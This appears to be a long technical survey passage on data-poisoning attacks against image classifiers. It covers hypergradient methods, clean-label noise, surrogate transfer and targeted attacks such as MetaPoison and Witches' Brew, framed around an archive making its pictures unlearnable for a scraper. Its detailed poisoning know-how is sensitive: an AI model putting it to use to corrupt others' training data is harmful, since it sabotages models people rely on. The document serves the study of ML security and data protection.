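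Even when the model is convex, the attacker's problem usually isn't, so Yuan and Wu slightly overstate the case when they write that the bilevel problem can then be solved exactly and efficiently. In the ridge example with no perturbation budget, an attacker who starts at x = 2 and follows the hypergradient will keep increasing x, and the error at (1, 1) will rise slowly towards 1. Setting x to −2 would have given an error of 2.25, but to get there the attacker would have to pass through values of x that help the victim. Costa and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with logistic regression on eight datasets. Their reformulation gave much tighter limits on the damage any attack could do, but it was still hard to prove that a particular attack was the best possible.

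### Why deep networks are different

The training loss of a deep network has many minima, and which one the victim reaches depends on the initial weights and the order of the batches. An attacker with full knowledge could repeat the victim's run exactly, but the formula would still be unreliable. It describes only how one minimum shifts when P changes slightly, and the same change could send training to a different minimum. Large networks also tend to have directions in which the weights can move without changing the training loss, and then H has no inverse. In addition, developers often stop training before the slopes reach zero.

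The size of the Hessian, H, is another obstacle. For a network with p weights, H has p² entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with p³ (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*). For the 20-layer ResNet with 270,000 weights, H has about 73 billion entries, which take up roughly 290 gigabytes at four bytes each. The 110-layer version would need more than 11 terabytes.

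Attackers can avoid storing H because they need only the product H⁻¹∇V, which they can approximate by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as two ordinary gradients. They can also approximate H⁻¹ with smaller matrices, one layer at a time. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses this approximation, and its tests include poisoning on handwritten digits. These methods reduce the computation but still rely on the zero-slope condition. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that such methods lose any guarantee of correctness on large non-convex models.

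The alternative is to drop the condition and differentiate through training itself. With plain gradient descent and step size η, each step is

new w = w − η ∇T(w, P).

P affects every training step, both directly and through the weights that earlier steps produced. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients through a chain of calculations, can work back from the last step to the first. But the gradient ∇T is already a derivative, so going back through each step requires second derivatives, and the ResNet recipe has 64,000 steps. The effects of successive steps also multiply, so the result can grow extremely large or shrink toward zero.

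The method also needs the weights from every step. Storing them would take about 69 gigabytes for the 20-layer ResNet, and ordinary backpropagation saves the intermediate results of every calculation within each step too. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that the simplest version would need terabytes even for a toy network trained on handwritten digits.

### What the clean-label limit takes away

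In the ridge example, changing the second label from 2 to −2 moves the trained weight to −0.5 and raises the error at (1, 1) to 2.25. Moving the input by 0.1 raises the error only to 0.036.

An attacker limited to small changes has to add up many weak effects. As long as the validation loss is roughly linear over the allowed range, the attacker can increase it by at most about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the hypergradient's entries. Reaching that maximum requires changing every colour value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Errors in the hypergradient therefore weaken this attack more than a dirty-label attack, where even randomly chosen false labels can do damage.

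Lowering accuracy everywhere is also a bigger task than changing one prediction. Demontis and colleagues judge that transferable generalization attacks are much harder to craft than transferable integrity attacks, because an integrity attack has to affect only a few chosen inputs. With a single target image, ∇V contains the slopes for one prediction, and in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, an attacker can often change that prediction without changing most others. In a generalization attack, ∇V is a sum over thousands of images. A change in the weights that spoils the prediction for one frog image may improve it for another, so part of the effect cancels.

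The correct labels also make the attack harder. An altered picture of a frog still looks like a frog and still has the label "frog", so the network may well learn something true about frogs from it, as it certainly will from any unaltered pictures in the training set.

Integrity attackers can sometimes avoid the bilevel problem. In the dog-and-fish attack, Shafahi and colleagues only had to make one picture's features resemble another's in a network they already had. An attacker who wants the classifier to fail on everything has no single picture to imitate.

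### Early ways round the problem

Muñoz-González and colleagues used back-gradient optimisation to address the memory problem. They replaced full training with a short run of gradient steps, between 60 and 200 in their main experiments. They then worked backwards from the final weights, reconstructing the earlier ones instead of storing them, and added up the effect of the poisoned example at each step.

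This gives up some accuracy. A short run may end far from where the victim's full training would, and reconstructing the earlier weights can also introduce errors. Muñoz-González and colleagues state that gradient descent with a fixed step size can be traced back exactly. Engstrom and colleagues disagree, and they seem to be right, because undoing a step requires the gradient at the old weights, which the attacker is trying to recover. The published algorithm uses the gradient at the new weights instead, which is a close approximation when the steps are small. Gradient descent with momentum, where each step also carries over part of the previous one, is reversible in principle, but rounding errors make the reconstruction inexact.

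The attack also did not use clean labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues copied training examples, changed their labels, and then optimised the inputs one example at a time. In spam filtering with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled about 15% of the data could raise the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to as much as 25%.

Adding 10 poisoned digits to 1,000 training pictures raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, but barely raised the error of a larger convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights. This was a small proof of concept at a poisoning rate of about 1%, so it does not settle how robust deep networks are, but it did show that a usable gradient was not enough to make the attack effective.

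The Return Favor Attack avoids differentiating through training. In *An Algorithm for Generating Invisible Data Poisoning Using Adversarial Noise*, Chan-Hon-Tong (2018) first picks bad weights that he wants the victim to end up with. He then alters each training picture slightly so that a network with those weights would give the picture its correct label more confidently. He hopes that training on these pictures will move the victim towards the bad weights "in return". Because the bad weights are fixed in advance, the attacker needs only ordinary gradients with respect to the pictures. Yuan and Wu put the running time at about 10 minutes.

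The attacker gives up the link between P and w⋆, because the calculation includes no check that training on the altered pictures leads to the chosen weights. Chan-Hon-Tong acknowledges that the algorithm has no theoretical justification. His experiments made success more likely by training only a support vector machine on top of frozen, pretrained layers. Training the support vector machine is a convex problem with one solution, which the poison can shift in the desired direction. A deep network trained from scratch may fit the altered pictures just as well with weights quite different from w⋆.

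In this setting, when Chan-Hon-Tong changed every colour value in the training set by at most 3 out of 255, accuracy fell from 75% to 48% on CIFAR-10 and from 53% to 22% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But he obtained the bad weights by training on the test pictures and reversing the result. He then measured the damage on those same pictures, so the figures probably overstate the effect on pictures the attacker has never seen.

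Yuan and Wu criticise such methods for treating the final weights as known and fixed. This criticism fits the Return Favor Attack well, but not back-gradient optimisation, which tracks how the weights respond to the poison over a shortened training run.

DeepConfuse, the 2019 attack by Feng and colleagues, accounts for some of that response with much less calculation. It trains a second neural network, the noise generator, which takes a picture and returns a perturbation within the budget, so the attacker optimises the generator's weights instead of 154 million separate colour values.

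The obvious approach would be to alternate between the two networks, improving the classifier on the noisy pictures and then adjusting the generator to hurt the classifier on clean ones. Feng and colleagues found that neither network settled down. Their solution was to split each of the 500 rounds into two stages:

1. Start a classifier from new random weights and train it on noisy pictures, keeping the generator fixed and recording the classifier's weights at every step.
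2. Go back through the record. At each point, take one trial step of training on the current noisy pictures, measure the resulting loss on the clean versions, and adjust the generator to increase that loss.

They also describe a version that saves memory by updating a copy of the generator while the classifier trains, so no record is needed.

DeepConfuse is feasible to compute because it differentiates through a single trial step, but this is also its main compromise. With step size η, the result is −η Mᵀ∇V, which is the hypergradient formula with η in place of H⁻¹. The attacker learns how the noise affects the classifier's next step but not how later steps will amplify or undo that effect. Visiting every stage of training, from many random starts, presumably makes up for some of this missing information, but it is slow, which is why poisoning CIFAR-10 takes days.

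Feng and colleagues tested the noise on new classifiers with the same architecture as the one used to design it. When all the training pictures were altered, accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.32% to 0.25% on handwritten digits. Guessing would get about 10% of the digits right, so the digit classifier had learned something systematically wrong. A crude hypergradient was evidently enough for an effective attack when the attacker could alter every picture.

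### Exact gradients have become affordable

The memory problem is now much smaller. Engstrom and colleagues introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that saves only a few intermediate training states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. For the 64,000 steps of the ResNet recipe, an attacker could keep roughly 120 states at a time and run about four times as many steps as ordinary training, plus the backward calculations. The resulting gradients are exact, and Engstrom and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 2 billion weights. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) treats such gradients as tractable at the scale of language-model training.

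However, even an exact gradient can be useless. With standard training procedures, Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite or unhelpful gradients, because a tiny change in the data could change the trained model erratically. They first had to make training smoother, for example by averaging neighbouring values inside the network instead of taking the largest, and by shrinking its final outputs.

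Engstrom and colleagues then poisoned 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and reduced test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. In their setup, the attacker could set pixels to any valid value and change the labels, so this was not a clean-label attack. The attacker also knew the victim's training procedure. When they trained on the same poisoned images with a standard version of the procedure, without the smoothing, accuracy fell less, from 92.8% to 82.6%, so some of the damage depended on that knowledge.

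## What more is lost when the victim's model is hidden?

The archive does not know how the scraper will train, so it cannot compute the victim's hypergradient. It could try to estimate the hypergradient by querying the victim, which means changing the data and observing how well the resulting classifier does. Or it could train a surrogate model and use the surrogate's hypergradient instead. Queries help a lot in evasion attacks but are close to useless in poisoning, so the attack depends almost entirely on the surrogate.

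### What a query costs

An attacker can estimate the slope of the loss without seeing inside the model by raising one value slightly, measuring the loss again, and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the value. In an evasion attack, each measurement requires sending one picture to a trained classifier, which takes a fraction of a second, and a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values to try.

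In poisoning, each query requires a complete retraining. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 × 3,072 = 153.6 million values, so estimating the gradient for a single update of the poison by changing each value in turn would take about 292 years at one minute per retraining.

The estimates would also be very noisy, because slightly changing one value in one picture has a far smaller effect than the random differences between training runs. The attacker would have to repeat each retraining many times and average the results, or get the victim to use the same random choices in every run.

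No scraper would retrain its model at the archive's request. The archive could retrain a model on its own computers, but that model would be a surrogate, whose gradients the archive can compute directly instead of estimating them from queries.

The usual way to save queries is to change all the values at once in a random direction. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, estimate the gradient as

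(d/μ) × [h(x + μu) − h(x)] × u.

Here x is the list of d numbers the attacker controls, h is the loss, u is a random direction of length 1, and μ is a small step size. The estimate points along u if a step in that direction raises the loss, and the opposite way if the step lowers it. The attacker averages these estimates over q random directions, which takes q + 1 evaluations of the loss however large d is.

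The saving makes the gradient estimate less accurate. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on its expected squared error. For small enough steps, this limit contains a term proportional to d/q. To keep that term fixed as d grows, the attacker has to increase q at the same rate, so an accurate gradient still takes roughly as much work as changing the values one by one.

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures how good the estimate is. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the attacker controls d numbers and estimates the gradient from q random directions, the cosine is typically about √(q/d). With five directions, it is about 0.22 when the attacker controls 100 numbers and about 0.0002 when the attacker controls 153.6 million.

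An attacker could reduce the number of values to optimize by adding the same pattern to every picture in a class, which leaves 30,720 values for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Estimating a gradient with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the true one would still take about 300 retrainings per update. The attacker could conceivably do that many on their own machines, but not on the victim's.

Liu and colleagues did carry out a query-based poisoning attack, on a much smaller problem. They generated 1,000 artificial examples with 100 features each and trained a logistic regression classifier on 700 of them. They poisoned 15% of the training examples by adding the same 100 numbers to each, without changing the labels. After 50,000 updates, each using five random directions, accuracy had fallen from 94% to below 70%, comparable to the result with true gradients.

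This evidence is weaker than it looks. The attacker could move each feature by up to 2, twice the features' standard deviation of 1, so the changes were not slight. The method also alternates between one small update of the poison and one small update of the classifier's weights. Each query returns the training loss for a combination of poison and weights that the attacker has picked, without retraining the classifier, and a real victim seems very unlikely to answer such queries. Counted this way, the attack used roughly 600,000 evaluations of the loss.

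Surrogates are much more common. Cinà and colleagues observed in 2022 that most black-box poisoning attacks up to then had relied on them.

### How much a surrogate's gradient is worth

Demontis and colleagues worked out what an attacker loses by following a surrogate's hypergradient instead of the victim's, assuming that the loss function is linear in the perturbation.

Let g be the victim's hypergradient and ĝ the surrogate's. For a perturbation δ, the victim's validation loss rises by δ · g, which means multiplying each change by the matching slope and adding up the results. Suppose the budget limits the length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to ε. A white-box attacker points δ along g and gains

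ε × (length of g).

An attacker with a surrogate can only point δ along ĝ, and gains

ε × (length of g) × (cosine of the angle between g and ĝ).

If the budget is 1, the victim's gradient has length 2, and the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's is 0.3, the white-box attacker raises the loss by 2 and the attacker with the surrogate raises it by 0.6. The surrogate attack has no effect when the cosine is zero, and it improves the victim's model when the cosine is negative. The length of the surrogate's gradient does not affect the result.

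Attacks on images usually limit the change to each colour value separately. The attacker moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's slope. This raises the victim's loss where the victim's slope has the same sign and lowers it where the sign is opposite. If the signs match for values that make up 65% of the victim's total absolute slope and are opposite for the other 35%, the attack achieves 30% of the white-box gain (65% minus 35%), while an even split would give no gain.

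Averaging the gradients of several surrogates can help. Suppose ten surrogates have gradients of equal length, each with a cosine of 0.3 with the victim's, and their errors point in unrelated directions. Averaging cancels much of the error and raises the cosine to about 0.7, so the gain in the example rises from 0.6 to 1.4. Real surrogates tend to share some of their errors, so averaging helps less in practice. Yuan and Wu's surrogate extends this idea by representing infinitely many networks.

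Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that decide how well an attack transfers:

- The size of the victim's gradients sets the ceiling for any attack. The victim can lower it with stronger regularisation, for example a larger penalty on large weights, which makes the trained model respond less to changes in the data.
- The alignment between surrogate and victim is the cosine in the formula. An attacker who cannot see the victim model cannot measure it.
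- The variability of the loss is how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker retrains it on a fresh sample of similar data.

Variability does not appear in the formula, but it matters because attackers take many steps uphill on the surrogate's loss and may end on a peak that exists only because of quirks in one training sample. The victim's loss may have no peak there. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient size and variability can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so a support vector machine with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to attack.

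### Where the linear approximation may fail

The formula is most reliable for small perturbations or nearly linear models. Clean-label perturbations change each colour value only slightly, but they can change a great many values. At a budget of 8/255, changing every value by the full amount gives a perturbation of length 1.7 for one CIFAR-10 picture and about 389 for the whole training set. The slopes could change a lot over that distance, so a cosine measured at the start may be a poor guide to its value at the end.

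A deep network also has no single hypergradient to align with, because random choices in training affect the victim's final weights. Even a surrogate that copies the whole recipe may therefore be imperfectly aligned with the victim. Engstrom and colleagues also ran into infinite or unhelpful gradients under standard training, which is another reason for doubt, because the angle between two unhelpful gradients means very little.

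Outside the linear approximation, a black-box attack can achieve a larger gain than a white-box one. A white-box attacker who follows the victim's gradients can get stuck at a poor local maximum that an attacker following a smoother surrogate might avoid. This happened in Demontis and colleagues' experiments.

### Poisoning handwritten digits

Demontis and colleagues ran their main poisoning test on the digits 8 and 9 from MNIST. The classifiers trained on 500 clean digits, and the attacker used another 1,000 to estimate the damage. The researchers added as many as 125 poisoned digits, or 20% of the final training set, and measured the error on 1,000 test digits. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

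The surrogates were logistic regression, ridge classifiers, and support vector machines with either linear or curved boundaries. Each model had a weakly regularised version, which can fit its training data closely, and a strongly regularised one. The victims also included random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) and neural networks, one of them convolutional.

Demontis and colleagues did not use neural networks as surrogates because they considered efficient generalization attacks on them an open problem. At the time, the only study of how such poison transfers was a preliminary one by Muñoz-González and colleagues, which covered very simple models. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) still describes these attacks as difficult because it is hard to measure how the trained weights respond to a poisoned example.

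The surrogates that transferred best were generally regularised about as much as the victim. The exceptions were strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates, which seemed to transfer better to linear victims in general. Gradient alignment between surrogate and victim predicted success fairly well. When their gradients pointed in similar directions, the two models led to similar poison, and the transferred attack came closer to the white-box one.

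In some pairings of surrogate and victim, the transferred attack did more damage than the white-box attack on the same victim. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother surrogates, which can help the attacker find higher peaks in the victim's loss.

Low variability turned out to matter less than alignment. For surrogates that were support vector machines, higher variability even went with better transfer.

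Random forests resisted the poison well, and so did neural networks when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these victims have enough capacity to memorise a few unusual digits without changing how they classify the rest. Among victims trained with the same algorithm, the strongly regularised versions resisted white-box attacks better.

A second test, on photographs of faces with 300 training examples per run, gave mostly similar results. This time, however, the surrogate's regularisation made no significant difference to the average transfer rate, with p-values between 0.11 and 0.75. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets.

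Hidden information seems to matter more in poisoning than in evasion. In the evasion tests on digits, strongly regularised surrogates worked better on average, even when the attacker had only a fifth as much data as the victim, so the attacker could do well without knowing much about the victim. A poisoner, by contrast, should ideally know how strongly the victim regularises. Demontis and colleagues mention that existing techniques for stealing a model's settings may reveal this. Query access to an earlier version of the model might be more useful for that than for estimating gradients.

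### From digits to clean-label attacks on deep networks

By today's definition, these digits were almost certainly dirty-label poison. The optimisation changes only the pixels of each poisoned digit, which makes it look like a clean-label attack, but the labels were already wrong. A survey by Cinà and colleagues, which shares several authors with the paper, lists the attack among those that alter both examples and labels. *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for the SecML software library, cites the paper as a source for its poisoning attacks, and SecML's code starts them from random examples "with flipped labels". The code also lets a poisoned example move a distance of up to a trillion, which is effectively no limit. Some of the published digits are also visibly distorted.

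Hiding the model should hurt clean-label attackers more than it hurt the attacker in Demontis and colleagues' experiments, who used false labels. False labels can do harm even when the surrogate's gradients are useless.

The explanation for why neural networks resisted poisoning may not apply to a scraper who trains only on the archive's altered pictures. Those networks always had at least four clean digits for every poisoned one, so they could memorise the poisoned digits and learn from the rest. The scraper has no clean pictures to learn from.

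Geiping and colleagues have since measured gradient alignment in deep networks, although not the kind in the formula. In their targeted clean-label attack, they compared the gradients of the attacker's loss and the ordinary training loss with respect to the same network's weights. Although they designed the poison for a single set of weights, the average alignment stayed positive throughout the training of an 18-layer ResNet. Poison designed at one point of training can therefore keep working at others, which is encouraging for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's weights. But this result doesn't show that two different architectures have similar hypergradients.

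For evasion, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tests surrogates trained on inputs altered to fool them (adversarial training). Attacks designed on these surrogates transferred better than attacks designed on ordinary ones, both within and between convolutional networks and vision transformers (networks that divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other). This fits the advice to use smooth surrogates for evasion, but it does not test the advice for poisoning, which is to match the surrogate to the victim's model.

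In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence on clean-label poison. They trained a noise generator with a surrogate classifier, altered every CIFAR-10 training picture by at most 8/255, and trained various victims on the altered pictures. They also ran several older attacks, including the error-minimising noise from *Unlearnable Examples*. The table gives the victims' accuracy on clean test pictures, in percent, first when the surrogate has the victim's architecture and then when it is an 18-layer ResNet.

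| Victim | No poison | FUSE, same architecture | FUSE, ResNet-18 | Error-minimising noise, same architecture | Error-minimising noise, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 94.37 | 9.54 | 11.39 | 11.83 | 17.90 |
| VGG-11 | 95.29 | 10.17 | 11.67 | 29.39 | 29.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.12 | 10.09 | 11.95 | 14.71 | 18.60 |
| Vision transformer | 72.34 | 10.07 | 10.87 | 29.68 | 24.37 |

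FUSE lost less than two percentage points when it used the wrong architecture. The error-minimising noise lost about six points at most. Against the vision transformer, the ResNet surrogate did better than the matching one, much like the surrogates that beat white-box attacks on digits.

An older method, Transferable Unlearnable Examples, transferred less well. When the surrogate was an 18-layer ResNet, it left a Swin transformer with 49.79% accuracy, compared with 15.52% for FUSE.

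Other recent studies also find that clean-label noise can survive a change of architecture. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) builds its noise on the features of an 18-layer ResNet and reports lower accuracy on every architecture it tests. *DiffUE* (2026) uses the same kind of surrogate against three other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and reports the lowest accuracies of all the methods it compares. It also maps which parts of a picture each victim relies on, and finds that its noise shifts them consistently across architectures.

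*DiffUE* concludes that architectural similarity affects transfer. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that other factors matter too, because their noise worked slightly better on the vision transformer than on the 50-layer ResNet, whose architecture is much closer to the surrogate's.

These results are good news for the archive, but they don't confirm the transfer formula. FUSE searches for noise that makes the training loss easy to reduce, rather than following the hypergradient, and Cai and colleagues report accuracies, not angles between gradients. Such noise may transfer because many networks learn the same easy patterns, even if their hypergradients have little in common. DeepConfuse, which also worked on unfamiliar networks, is closer to the theory because it follows a crude version of the hypergradient.

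A scraper can hide more than the model's architecture. Cai and colleagues tried their noise on CLIP, a model already trained on pairs of pictures and text, and retrained only its last visual block and its pooling layer. Their noise lowered accuracy from 90.52% to 86.24%, while the five older attacks each lowered it by less than one point. The scraper also might not be training a classifier. *When Priors Backfire* tests its noise on Pascal VOC 2012, where the model has to mark out objects in a picture, and reports lower performance for several classes of object but not all.

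## How much does each missing piece of knowledge cost the attacker?

The archive lacks several kinds of knowledge at once. To find out which gap matters most, an experimenter would start with an attacker who knows everything and remove one kind of knowledge at a time. Researchers have done this mainly with targeted clean-label attacks, which are integrity attacks meant to make the trained classifier mislabel one particular image.

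Making a model mislabel one chosen picture is easier than ruining its accuracy on all new pictures. Huang and colleagues built MetaPoison for single targets, and when they used it to raise error on all new pictures, the victims' error rose by only a few percentage points. They attributed this to the number of constraints, because the poison has to work against every picture in a held-out set. Geiping and colleagues had the same problem with just a few targets. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, their Witches' Brew attack made the victim mislabel a single target 90% of the time. With four targets, the success rate for each was 36%, and with 16 targets and four times as much poison it was 18%.

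The success rates in these experiments are therefore far higher than the archive could expect at the same poisoning rate. The drops in success are more useful, because they show which gaps in knowledge weaken the poison. Nearly all the experiments date from 2018 to 2021.

### One missing item at a time

Suciu and colleagues tested their FAIL model with a targeted attack called StingRay. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to classify a picture of a dog as a cat. The attacker looks for correctly labelled cat pictures whose internal representations in the surrogate model are already close to the dog's. The attacker then changes fewer than 110 pixels in each one to bring the representations closer still, and trains the surrogate on the altered pictures. If the surrogate now classifies the dog as a cat, the attacker sends the altered pictures to the victim.

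Actual success is the share of targets for which the poison worked on both the surrogate and the victim. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with full knowledge reached 70% over 100 targets. Using a surrogate with one layer too few lowered this to 65%, and using one with narrower layers lowered it to 67%. An attacker with 70% of the training data reached 68%. Two attackers with 80% of the training data, plus different amounts of similar data, reached 69% and 62%.

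In another test, the attacker could not see the edges of the pictures, as if the victim's camera had an unknown angle. Success was 71% when a border three pixels wide was missing and 63% when the border was six pixels wide. (The paper describes these cases as 66% and 39% of the pixels hidden. But a 32-by-32 picture without a three-pixel border still has 66% of its pixels, so these seem to be the visible shares.)

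These losses are hard to tell from chance. With 100 targets, the standard error is between four and five points. Even when the attacker had full knowledge, the poison worked for 78% of the targets on the attacker's own copy of the network but only 70% on the victim, because the software did not process the pictures in a fixed order. This eight-point drop from randomness alone is at least as large as the loss from any missing piece of knowledge.

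An evasion attack in the same paper depended much more on knowing the victim's architecture. Suciu and colleagues used an established method to alter handwritten digits from MNIST, and it fooled the victim 80% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. Success fell to 10% when the surrogate had one layer too few, and to 20% when its layers were narrower. These figures count every attempt, including those that failed on the surrogate. By the same measure, StingRay succeeded 74% of the time with full knowledge, and 68% and 72% with the two wrong architectures. Demontis and colleagues had found roughly the opposite, with hidden information mattering more in poisoning than in evasion.

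StingRay's resilience on images may be largely due to the victim updating an already trained classifier with small batches that the attacker partly or wholly fills. Suciu and colleagues used whichever share of poison worked best. A successful attack took about 16 poisoned images on average, a tiny fraction of the 50,000 training images but a large part of the final few updates. A victim that shuffled them into the full training set and trained from random weights would dilute them far more.

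The attacker had no such help in the malware test, where the victim was Drebin, a linear classifier that uses 545,333 yes-or-no features to sort Android apps into harmless and malicious. The victim was trained from scratch, and the attacker could add up to 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. The success rate fell to 33% when the surrogate used a different training algorithm, and to 35% when it was the right type of classifier with the wrong settings. Attackers who knew a tenth of the training apps succeeded 27% of the time. Those who knew none and had to collect similar apps succeeded 21% or 29% of the time, depending on how many they collected.

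Hiding features from the attacker reduced the attack's success the most. Success fell to 12% when the attacker knew 60% of the features and to 3% when the attacker knew 20%. In the second case, the attack appeared to succeed on the surrogate 79% of the time, so the attacker was badly overconfident. This item is less of a concern for the archive, because the features of a photograph are its pixels.

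### Copying the target's internal representation

Shafahi and colleagues' Poison Frogs attack, which produced the dog-and-fish result, uses a method called feature collision. "Feature" has a different meaning here. It refers to one of the numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for a picture, and the last layer classifies the picture from these numbers. Write f(x) for the whole list of them. Given a target t and an ordinary picture b from another class, the attacker looks for the picture x that minimises

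‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term is small when the network represents x and the target similarly. The second is small when x still looks like b, and a larger β gives this term more weight. The match can be very close when the network is frozen and the attacker knows it. Shafahi and colleagues still had 100% success in the dog-and-fish test when they changed each colour value by at most 2/255.

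The method is much weaker when the victim retrains every layer. In one experiment, the network initially represented a single poisoned frog like the target airplane. During training, its early layers changed until it represented the poisoned frog like other frogs, while the target stayed grouped with other airplanes. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made about 50 poisoned pictures from different originals and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30% opacity. Attacks on airplanes that the network was already unsure about succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for randomly chosen airplanes.

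Their attacker always knew the network. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested an attacker who didn't. Feature-collision poison designed on a small network of the older AlexNet type worked 92% of the time on that network but only 4% of the time on an 18-layer ResNet. The ResNet seems to resist this attack whether or not the attacker knows about it, so the drop may not come from not knowing the architecture. In a separate test with ResNet-18 victims, apparently with poison designed on the same architecture, feature collision also worked only 4% of the time.

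### Surrounding the target

Feature collision has to match hundreds or thousands of internal numbers, and poison that matches them in one network will probably miss in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, asked for less. Their Convex Polytope attack tries to surround the target with k poisoned pictures, x₁ to xₖ, so that

f(t) = c₁f(x₁) + … + cₖf(xₖ),

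where every c is at least zero and they add up to 1. The target's representation is then a weighted average of the poisoned pictures' representations.

This is enough because the last layer is a linear classifier, which separates classes with flat boundaries. If two points are on the same side of a flat boundary, everything between them is too. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the equation holds, any linear classifier that labels all the poisoned pictures "ship" must also label the target "ship".

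The weights c can differ from one surrogate to the next, so the target only has to be somewhere inside the surrounded region in each network. This makes it practical to design the poison on many surrogates at once. Zhu and colleagues used 18, three from each of six architectures. They also used dropout, which switches off random neurons, while designing the poison to imitate a larger collection of networks with little extra computation.

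In their main test, the victim froze a pretrained network and retrained its last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. Five of these (1%) were poisoned pictures of ships, and the targets were 50 pictures of frogs. The perturbation budget was a generous 0.1 (about 25/255). Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight victim architectures, two of which were not among the surrogates. Feature collision, using the same surrogates, never succeeded more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues chose training settings to make the victim overfit its 500 pictures, which helps both attacks.

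Poison could still transfer, even to unfamiliar architectures, when the victim's training data was hidden and the surrogates shared no training pictures with the victim's pretrained network. It transferred better to large networks than to small ones, perhaps because large networks fit the poisoned pictures more closely.

When the victim retrained all its layers, the original attack almost never worked. Surrounding the target in several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% against every victim whose architecture was among the surrogates. GoogLeNet, whose architecture differed more from those of the surrogates, remained very hard to attack. So not knowing the architecture hindered the attacker more when training also changed the victim's features.

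### Looking two steps ahead

A scraper that starts from random weights has no pretrained representation for the attacker to copy. MetaPoison therefore goes back to the bilevel problem, but differentiates through only two steps of training. Starting from weights w₀, the attacker computes

w₁ = w₀ − η∇T(w₀, P)

w₂ = w₁ − η∇T(w₁, P),

where T is the training loss, P the perturbations and η the step size, as before. The attacker then adjusts P to lower the loss that a network with weights w₂ gives for the target image with the wrong label.

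Even with the finished poison, the surrogates on average still classified the target correctly after two steps. But the victim trains for thousands of steps, and many small pushes in the same direction add up.

Looking only a short way ahead in training saves computation, and Huang and colleagues argue that it also suits an attacker who doesn't know the victim's random choices. An exact gradient for one long training run would fit the poison to that run's initial weights and batch order. This argument still matters now that Engstrom and colleagues' 2025 method can compute gradients through a whole training run, because the attacker still has to guess the victim's random choices.

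The attack uses 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training, to deal with this uncertainty. Poison from a single surrogate was ineffective, and using more than about 24 helped little. Restarting the surrogates from new random weights raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Huang and colleagues based that comparison on 100 victim training runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

MetaPoison poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, plus a slight shift in colour. Between 40% and 90% of attacks worked on victim models trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the classes. When the victim started from a pretrained network that the attacker knew, about 25 poisoned pictures gave 100% success. Knowing the initial weights therefore seems to help the attacker a lot, although the pretrained network had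 already learned the task, which may also have made the attack easier.

Huang and colleagues then changed the victim's training without redesigning the poison. Different regularisation had little effect, while data augmentation and large changes in step size or batch size lowered success somewhat. Changing the architecture had uneven effects. Poison crafted on a 20-layer ResNet worked more than 70% of the time on both other architectures they tried, but poison crafted on one of those, VGG13, worked far less well on the ResNet. An attacker who cannot see the victim's architecture can still choose the surrogate's, and this choice greatly affects success.

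### Matching gradients

Witches' Brew also removes the look-ahead. If the attacker could add the target image to the training set with a false label, ordinary training would teach the network that label. A clean-label attacker can't use false labels, but can try to make correctly labelled images change the weights in the same way.

Let a be the gradient of the loss on the target with the false label, and p the average gradient of the loss on the poisoned pictures with their correct labels, both with respect to the weights of a trained surrogate. The attacker adjusts the poisoned pictures to minimise

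1 − (a · p) / (length of a × length of p).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the network had two weights, with a = (3, 4) and p = (4, 3), the cosine would be 0.96. A training step of −0.01p would lower the loss on the poisoned pictures by about 0.25 and the attacker's loss by almost as much, about 0.24.

Geiping and colleagues prove that each training step lowers the attacker's loss as long as the steps are small enough and the cosine between the gradient of that loss and the victim's full training gradient stays positive. The attacker cannot guarantee a positive cosine throughout training, because the method matches gradients at only one set of weights and the victim passes through many others.

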